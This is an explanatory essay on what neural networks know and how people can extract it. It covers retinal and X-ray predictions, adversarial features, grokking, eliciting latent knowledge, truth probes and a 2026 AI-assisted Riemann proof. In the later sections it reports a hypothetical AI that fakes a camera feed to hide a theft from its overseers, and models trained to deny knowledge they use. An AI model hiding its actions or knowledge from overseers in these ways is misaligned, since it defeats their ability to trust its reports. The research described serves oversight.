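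Consistency is another check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Someone who had never heard of Newton could see that the five formulas recovered from the orbit network contradict one another. But this check can only expose a failure, because a system can be consistently wrong.

Researchers can also try to work out a network's rule by examining its internals, as they have with a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic). But Liu and colleagues point out that their probes had the same limitation as the other tests. The researchers found the force and the ellipse because they knew to look for them.

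## Medical images: what networks read and doctors cannot see

Researchers studying orbits knew the law and had to find out whether a network was using it, but those studying medical images often have the right answers without knowing a rule that links them to the images. Hospitals record each patient's sex, for example, so a network's guess can be checked even if no doctor can tell what in the image indicates it.

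### Sex from a photograph of the eye

A *fundus photograph* shows the back of the eye, including the retina, blood vessels and optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors use these photographs to look for disease, but they knew of no reliable difference between men's and women's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex, age and blood pressure. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. The work appeared in a journal in 2018.

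The networks predicted sex with an *AUC* of 0.97 in both groups. If each photograph gets a score for how likely it is to show a man's eye, then

AUC = P(a random man's score is higher than a random woman's)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three men score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three women score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The man scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

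Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated this result. Others soon found the signal too, though it was usually weaker. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot and colleagues, 2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank and was right 86.5% of the time. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, it was right 78.6% of the time overall, 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease at the centre of the retina.

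Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that mattered most to the predictions. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 heatmaps for predictions of sex, without knowing what the network had predicted. They agreed that 78% highlighted the optic disc and 71% the blood vessels. But a heatmap shows only which regions mattered, not what the network detected there. These heatmaps also came from smaller networks than the ones that scored 0.97.

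The photographs were less useful for predicting heart attacks and similar events over the next five years. A network using only the photograph had an AUC of 0.70, while SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, had 0.72. Combining the two also gave 0.72. With only 105 such events in the test group, Poplin and colleagues could have missed a small benefit, but they found no sign that the photograph added to what doctors could already learn by other means.

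### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. They used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. Networks tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on still had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks also predicted race from CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms (AUC 0.81).

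Radiologists generally believe that they can't do this, but the article gives no scores for radiologists on the same images, so their inability is assumed, while the machine's ability was measured. The assumption is probably right, given the results of the researchers' own attempts to find the signal. The table shows some of these attempts, which used different collections.

| Information available to the program | AUC for race |
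|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 |
| Chest X-ray without its brightest areas, such as bone | 0.96 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |

In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the X-ray as from the whole. The researchers also filtered the images to keep only fine detail. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the results were X-rays, but networks trained on such images still predicted race well.

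When the researchers trained a network on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may contribute more to the signal than the other experiments suggest, or the network may have done worse because balancing the groups left fewer images to learn from.

### How the picture was taken

Networks could predict race better than chance even when the researchers shrank each X-ray to 4 × 4 pixels. Sixteen pixels can't show much anatomy, so some of the signal must lie in the general pattern of brightness. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels had each shade of grey and discarded the pixels' positions. Programs could still predict race better than chance from the counts.

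An X-ray's brightness depends on the patient's body, the machine and its settings, and the software that processes the image. Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that in two of their collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, hospitals took X-rays the same way for patients of every race. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, examined the same two collections and found that differences in how staff took and processed the images influenced the networks' predictions of race. These differences partly reflected biases in the original hospital data.

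Networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays wrongly call some groups of patients, including Black patients, healthy more often than others. Lotter reduced this bias by correcting for the technical differences, without using any information about race.

So part of what looked like a hidden fact about patients' bodies came from how hospitals had taken the images. Similar shortcuts have misled researchers before. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes networks that predicted pneumonia by recognising where the X-ray came from. Technical differences probably don't explain everything, though, and nobody has fully explained the rest. Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

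### Teaching people to see the difference

The search for the signal in the retina has produced something that people can use. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network to predict sex and studied pictures of what influenced it. From these they wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They then measured the 14 features in a second set of photographs, where nine differed between the sexes, and measured those nine again in a third set, where five still did. On average, men's retinas had:

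- a greater total length of blood vessels
- more branching points
- more branches
- more of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels
- a darker area around the optic disc

Testing the features twice makes luck an unlikely explanation. If all 14 guesses had been wrong and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect an average of 14 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.035 guesses to pass both tests. The measurements also didn't rely on the network's output. But they don't prove that the network used these five features, and researchers raise the same objection to probes.

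The team then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise. The researchers' institute, VCHRI, reports in *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that both groups were right about 50% of the time before training, no better than chance, and about 66% afterwards. This is a teaching test like the one with AlphaZero and the grandmasters, but here the researchers could explain in words what they were teaching.

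It also changes how we should classify the signal. Anyone can see blood vessels in a fundus photograph, so at least part of the signal that seemed imperceptible was visible, but nobody had known that the vessels were worth comparing.

The trained doctors still did much worse than the best networks. Ipek Oruç, who leads the research, thinks that more differences remain for people to discover. The remainder may also consist of a great many faint cues, which would be harder to teach. Suppose men and women differ by d standard deviations on each of n independent cues, and a network adds them up. If each cue follows a bell curve, then

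AUC = Φ(d√n / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 0.1, a single cue gives an AUC of 0.53, which nobody would notice. A hundred such cues give 0.76, and 700 give 0.97. Real cues would overlap, so a network would need more of them, and nobody has shown that the retinal networks work like this. But if they do, the rest of the signal is too long to survey, and no short list of features will bring a doctor up to the network's level.

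### Patterns that mean nothing to people

Some useful patterns may have no description that a person would recognise. The best evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, everyday photographs with imperceptible changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter patterns that help to predict what is in a picture, though many researchers had taken the errors for glitches.

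Take a network that separates dogs (y = +1) from cats (y = −1). A feature f turns a picture x into a number. It is *useful* if it tends to have the right sign:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E means the average over all pictures. It is *robust* if this is still true after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker could make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose the average for ear shape is 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. Ear shape is still useful at 0.7. A faint texture might have an average of 0.3, which an attacker can lower by 0.5 to −0.2, so that it indicates the wrong animal. The texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it rewards a network for using both features.

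Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the second kind of feature could be enough by itself:

1. They took a picture, say of a dog, and picked another class for it, say "cat".
2. They changed the picture imperceptibly until a trained network labelled it a cat.
3. They filed it under "cat", although it still looked like a dog to any person.
4. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on normal pictures with the correct labels.

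On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network was right 95.3% of the time, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. The new network had learned from pictures that looked mislabelled to people, but it was still right 63.3% of the time when those wrong labels were chosen at random.

The changes might have introduced some visible clues, and Gabriel Goh found that these could account for a small part of the score. Another version of the experiment deals with this problem. The researchers gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would then have called normal dogs cats and been wrong almost every time. The network they trained was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned useful patterns that people don't see.

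*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular network.

It isn't clear that the signals in X-rays are fragile in this way, since the race signal survived cropping and a good deal of noise. But random noise is a much weaker test than a change designed to fool the network. The experiment with photographs mainly makes it more believable that a network could get correct information from an image in which experts see nothing.

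### Real feature or artefact?

A pattern in an image can predict well without being part of the thing pictured. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) gives the example of lens flare, the bright spots and rings that appear when a camera points towards a strong light. These help you locate the light, but they are not in the scene itself. Buckner calls a useful pattern added by the method of observation an *artefact*.

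The opposite mistake is to dismiss a pattern because people can't see it. Many birds have one more type of colour receptor than we do, so plumage that looks dull to us may have striking contrasts for them. Those contrasts are real and may matter a great deal to a bird choosing a mate.

Buckner suggests three ways to tell the difference. We can find out how the pattern arises, look for it with very different methods, or change it and see whether anything else changes. Lotter's study found out how part of the race signal arises, and that part turned out to resemble lens flare. Delavari and colleagues came close to using a very different method when they measured blood vessels directly. Training several networks on the same kind of image is less convincing, because they could all pick up the same artefact.

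Whether something is an artefact also depends on what the researcher is studying. An X-ray machine's settings are a nuisance to someone looking for pneumonia, but a difference in settings between racial groups would be a discovery for someone investigating whether hospitals treat all patients alike.

### Newer work on biomarkers

A *biomarker* is a measurable sign of something about the body, such as a disease. If researchers could regularly extract new biomarkers from networks, medicine would benefit even if the networks understood nothing. Delavari's group continued this work in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), which inspects a network for differences in how diabetic eye disease affects men and women. The researchers chose 2,967 photographs so that the men and women matched in age, ethnicity and severity of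 disease, which should remove several possible shortcuts. But the same laboratory did this study, and it was investigating a different question, so the study doesn't independently confirm the five earlier features.

Other researchers use a network's output as the biomarker without identifying what the output is based on. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (2025) subtracts a person's real age from the age a network predicts from their retina. The gap was associated with dementia, heart disease, death from any cause, and genes related to longevity. These links are a good reason to think the gap reflects something about the body, but a doctor can't learn from them what an "old" retina looks like.

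A third approach is to train a program on normal images and have it flag anything unusual. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, conclude that such programs can find known signs of retinal disease without anyone labelling the signs first. They describe discovering new signs as a potential benefit. The programs currently work best on signs with strong contrast and clear outlines, which doctors are also least likely to have missed.

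### Detecting is not explaining

The retinal networks had information that doctors lacked. If understanding is equated with performance, this may be enough to say that they understood something about eyes. But a metal detector also finds coins that nobody can see, and few people would say that it understands them. The networks are more flexible than a metal detector because they learned what to respond to, but their task was to report a patient's sex, which they could do without representing why men's and women's eyes differ.

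The people who learned the five features don't know this either. They know that a longer network of vessels means the eye is more likely to be a man's, much as the driver in Queloz and Beckmann's example knows what a red gauge means. The cause might involve body size, blood pressure or hormones, and researchers would expect different results from each. If body size is responsible, the difference should shrink when they compare men and women of the same height. If hormones are responsible, the retina might change in patients who begin hormone treatment. A network's prediction could help researchers detect such a change, but they would still have to think of the possible causes and design the comparisons.

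## Looking inside a network for what it knows

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, then edited the network to check their explanation. Nobody has yet extracted a complete rule from the much larger networks that tell men's retinas from women's.

### Addition on a circle

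Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Modulo 113, the count returns to 0 at 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17 instead of 130. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 17 comes just before 18.

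The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is how many times the numbers wind round the circle. It then combines a and b using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

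cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 only when c is the right answer.

Take 60 + 70 with k = 14. On this circle 60 lies at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°, so the first identity gives

(−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884) = 0.786

which is the cosine of 38.2°. (It is also the cosine of −38.2°, but the second identity rules that out.) The number 17 lies at 38.2° too.

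One value of k doesn't reliably pick out the answer, so the network uses five and adds up the scores. The table shows three candidate answers, without the different weights that the real network gives the five values.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
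| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, 25 would score almost as well as 17. The other values settle it.

The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores. Editing the network gave better evidence because, unlike a successful probe, it showed that the network relied on what the researchers found in it. Removing any one of the five values of k made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple formulas, the error rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

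Nobody taught the network this method, but anyone who knows the identities can check it. The network had rediscovered mathematics that humans already knew. It contained something like EQUATION, one of the two made-up programs for falling objects. But its grasp was narrow, since it couldn't add modulo 114, which a person who understood the method could do at once.

### From memorising to a rule

The same network had started out more like LOOK-UP. For the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, it mainly memorised them. Its answers to new sums stayed poor until around pass 9,400, then improved to nearly 100% correct. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

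Nanda and colleagues reran their edits on saved copies of the network from different points in training. The circular method had been developing since about pass 1,400, and the sudden improvement came when the network lost its memorised answers. For about 8,000 passes, then, a performance test would not have detected the method that was already forming.

The researchers attribute this to a training rule that penalises large weights, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation. Without this penalty or something similar, their networks never moved from memorisation to the circular method. This fits Queloz and Beckmann's proposal that pressure towards brevity helps produce models people can read, although small weights are not quite the same as a short description.

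The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking progress. It also notes that they typically work out the finished mechanism first and then look for it at earlier stages. That approach is much less useful for spotting an unfamiliar ability before it shows.

### Same answers, different methods

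Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method. They call the first method Clock and the second Pizza. A Pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies 15° past the top. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock, the sum of 10 and 3 on a clock.

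This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, but the sums are different. A Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles on which different numbers lie opposite each other. The weakness still leaves a trace, because the score for the right answer contains the extra factor

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

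which shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides. In one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. When the researchers cut that network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. A Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

The method a network learned depended on design details such as its width, and some networks used both methods at once. Two networks can therefore give the same answers but reach them in different ways and be fragile in different places. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats this as a safety problem, since several algorithms can fit the training data equally well and training doesn't reveal which one it selected.

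McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder fits several numbers, but only 10 fits both. In the networks, each value of k narrows down the answer in a similar but approximate way. In the table, for example, k = 14 leaves both 17 and 25 as candidates. The researchers found the same pattern in networks with one to four layers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also concludes that networks probably learn modular addition in a common way, and adds that the discs inside Pizza networks are flat projections of a doughnut shape.

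Both descriptions can be correct. Whether two networks understand addition in the same way depends on how detailed the comparison is, as it would for two people who use different written methods for long division.

Explanations can also fit well and still be wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained networks that combine permutations (ways of reordering a list) with a generalised form of the circular method. Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found a different mechanism in networks trained on the same task. It recommends treating every proposed mechanism as a theory until it has been thoroughly tested. Even careful tests may not rule out all but one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation of how they computed simple logical functions, and several different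 algorithms passed the tests for the same network.

### The diamond in the vault

Everyone who studied these networks already knew the right answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how people could extract a fact from a network when they can't check it themselves.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault fitted with a camera and machinery. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. The AI searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

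The predictor must take the tampering into account to forecast that picture correctly, so Christiano and colleagues say that it "knows" about the tampering. The AI's plan may be too long for people to follow, but they would easily understand that the diamond was gone if they were told.

One option is to add a *reporter*, another part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People can train it on cases they understand and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they don't. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents, while the *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video.

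| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The thief fails, as the video shows | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No |
| The thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates them, and people can't include it in training unless they notice the fake. If people mislabel some examples, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable system might find a way around those too.

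The direct translator also has to match the predictor's concepts to human ones. The predictor might record what occupies every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". That translation is easy, but it could be far harder if the predictor divided up the world in a way that had no obvious human counterpart.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, so they reject a training method if they can think of any plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that training might produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

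### Probes for truth

Experiments can say more about that. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find truth in a language model's activations without telling the probe which statements are true. The probe, known as CCS, looks at a statement and its negation, for example "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If it gives them probabilities p and q of being true, training minimises the average of

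(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from always outputting 0.5. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

The probe is trained without human labels, so it can't copy people's mistakes from them. But negating a statement reverses its truth and usually also reverses whether most people would agree with it, so a probe could satisfy the formula and still behave like a human simulator. The formula also doesn't show which of the two answers means "true", so in practice researchers use some labelled examples to decide. Fabien Roger found that even certain probes with random weights scored well after this step alone. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that the method works mainly because of the paired statements rather than the formula.

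*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested such probes on models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In addition questions with "Bob", for example, the models accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained 96 such models, using eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

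They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A probe that learned Bob's answers predicted the truth with an average AUC of 0.53, while one trained on correct answers with Alice reached 0.87. The best probe tested reached 0.79, closing about three quarters of that gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap. The activations therefore often contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

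The averages hide big differences between subjects. On hard questions, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere but only 40% for school science. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking Bob's answer.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, even though its advantage was supposed to be that it could use questions nobody can label. A separate program that detected unusual activity, without identifying the right answer, did better at its own task, distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95.

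This is encouraging evidence that a probe can separate truth from a model's output. But it doesn't show that a probe can separate truth from what a well-informed person would believe. The researchers had to choose questions with known answers, so a probe that tracked such a person's beliefs would also have passed. The mistakes were also easy to isolate, because a single name triggered them.

### Newer ways to ask

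Examining a network's activations isn't always the best way to find out what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The most effective method in every setting needed no access to the network's internals. An investigator wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. The hidden facts were simple and the investigators could recognise them, so the results provide little evidence about facts that nobody would understand.

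*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report on it, instead of using a separate program to read the activations. This persona can use the model's own internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good the oversight is, from poor to good, and then asks it to answer as though an ideal evaluator were judging it. Both ideas are reasonable, but people can check the answers only up to the limit of their own ability. Beyond that limit, the second method has to extrapolate, and people may be unable to tell an answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator from one that would satisfy only a good one.

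### New words for machine concepts

An honest reporter can still be hard to understand if no human word fits what it reports. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines should develop new words for each other's concepts. They worry that familiar labels mislead. For instance, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would remind people that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out.

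To create a word, Hewitt and colleagues add an entry to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before unless somebody uses the word. They taught the model Gemma three words:

- One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Without it, Gemma never produced the 400 to 1,000 words requested, and with it many more of its answers did.
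- Another asked for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. The new word made the guesses much more varied.
- The third stood for what Gemma itself rated as a good answer. Gemma gave answers to "extremely good" requests, with the new word in place of "good", an average of 3.8 out of 5. "Extremely not good" got 3.2 and sometimes produced refusals.

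The first two words teach the machine human ideas, so only the third is relevant to whether people can learn a machine's concepts. People learned a modest amount from it. The researchers describe the "good" answer as effusive and rich in language, qualities that existing words cover well enough. A stronger experiment would give people examples of a new word and test whether they could apply it to new cases, as researchers did with the concept vectors they used to teach grandmasters.

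One objection to coining new words is that people can already combine existing ones into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but point out that without the word "house", you would have to repeat its description every time and couldn't form "houseboat". New words are therefore useful, but humans may still be able to understand a concept they have no word for. For example, the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, roughly a warm and sociable cosiness, has no exact English equivalent, but English speakers can learn what it means.

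Others expect the problem to disappear as larger models come to share more human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues think the gap between human and machine concepts will widen once machines can do things that people can't. Neither side has measured whether the gap is shrinking or growing. The networks that added numbers arrived at familiar ideas without being shown them, but addition has far fewer workable methods than most tasks people want to understand, so networks trained on those tasks may not do the same.

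### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activity that already have a connection to words. They work at Anthropic, and much of their study concerns its Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the words that the model produces, either immediately or later. For layer ℓ they compute

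J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the list of activations in that layer and h_final the list in the last one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts, which filters out effects peculiar to one of them. For any new input, the lens then gives a ranked list of the words that the layer's activations would tend to make the model say.

The list often contains words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". In other examples, it showed that the model had detected an error in computer code or identified what a protein does from its sequence alone. For a model that the researchers knew was disposed to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". The lens does something close to what Christiano and colleagues wanted from a reporter, but nobody has shown that it would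 work on a fact that people couldn't confirm another way.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed this word-linked activity. The model still wrote fluently and handled many simple inferences, but it did poorly on more complicated reasoning. So the activity contributes to the model's reasoning and doesn't only reflect processing done elsewhere. The researchers compare this activity to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, a limited store of information that many brain processes can use and that people can report. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

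Outside researchers have begun to scrutinize the findings. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on them as neuroscientists in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged questions with the team while it was revising its report, so their response is informed, but it is not a replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

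Most of the features the researchers could identify in the model lay outside the word-linked part, so asking a model to explain itself may miss much of what it computes. But people can sometimes understand computations that have no link to words. They worked out the addition network's method even though it produced no words. The lens is also limited because it can only return entries from the model's existing vocabulary, usually single words or parts of words, so an unfamiliar concept will show up as the nearest familiar ones. Hewitt and colleagues' warning about the sentiment neuron applies here too.

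### Parts that nobody has explained

Even in the addition network, 79 of the 512 units in the layer that Nanda and colleagues examined didn't closely follow a formula with a single value of k. When the researchers kept only the parts of each unit's activity that their explanation predicted, the network's error fell by 77%. The unexplained parts were, on balance, adding to the error, so they are not good evidence of some further insight.

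An unexplained part of a network can also turn out to do something ordinary. Zhong and colleagues found, by trying every possible input, that one layer of the Pizza network doubles an angle, but they didn't explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) then explained the layer's method as a form of numerical integration, a standard way to estimate an area by adding up thin strips.

Before asking what an unexplained part of a network represents, researchers need to find out whether the network uses it. They can remove the part, or replace its activations with those from a different input, and see whether the answer changes. If nothing changes, the part may be a leftover from training, though another part may be compensating for its loss. If performance drops, the part matters, but it could contain a real insight, a shortcut or hundreds of faint cues like those suspected in the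 retinal networks.

Failure to explain part of a network is weak evidence that people can't understand it. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network on one simple task. Large language models have far more components, and most of those are probably unexplained because nobody has studied them closely.

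## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checked before it was understood

Unlike a network's activations, proofs are normally written for people to follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The published form was far too long for anyone to read through, but by the next day computers had checked every step. People are still working out why the argument succeeds.

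### What the hypothesis says

A prime number, such as 7 or 13, is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these densities gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x, which mathematicians write as li(x). Up to a million, the estimate is 78,628, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498.

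The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, limits how bad this estimate can get. It is a statement about the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2 the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had already shown that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about the primes:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

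Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and extended the function to values of s where the sum has no finite total. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains that the extended function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and infinitely many other zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. The first is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

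Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave from a zero with real part σ grows like x^σ. When x is a trillion, x^0.5 is one million and x^0.9 is about 63 billion, so a single zero in the wrong place would eventually spoil the estimate. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then li(x) is off by less than

√x × ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. For a million this allows an error of about 550.

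An online database lists more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all with real part 1/2. This doesn't prove the hypothesis, because a pattern can hold in every computed case and still fail elsewhere. For example, li(x) is larger than the number of primes up to x in every case computed so far, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often.

Alpöge's proof also covers the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. One of them is

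1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

which compares primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3.

### Six weeks with Claude

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had reported that Claude, when asked to try the Riemann hypothesis, couldn't resolve it but produced a different new result. Alpöge began his own attempt in earnest on 6 October. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he dated the breakthrough to 15 November and the generalised version to the next day. On 20 November he posted a four-page statement and 17,374,215 lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, in 175,187 files, but no paper.

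The proof builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method depends on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting each root as many times as it repeats. So if you can build such a polynomial with a fivefold root at every point you want to count, there are at most 20 points. You can detect repeated roots with calculus. For example, (x − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 1. But nobody can differentiate a whole number in this way, so the method doesn't carry over directly to primes.

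Whole numbers do have something like a repeated root, since 250, for example, is divisible by 5 three times. A much older argument shows how divisibility can limit the number of primes. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, and this number is

(20 × 19 × … × 11) / (10 × 9 × … × 1)

The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 all appear on the top of the fraction and nothing on the bottom cancels them, so their product must divide 184,756 and can't be larger than it. The product is in fact 46,189. The same argument limits the product of the primes between any n and 2n, but that limit is far too loose to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

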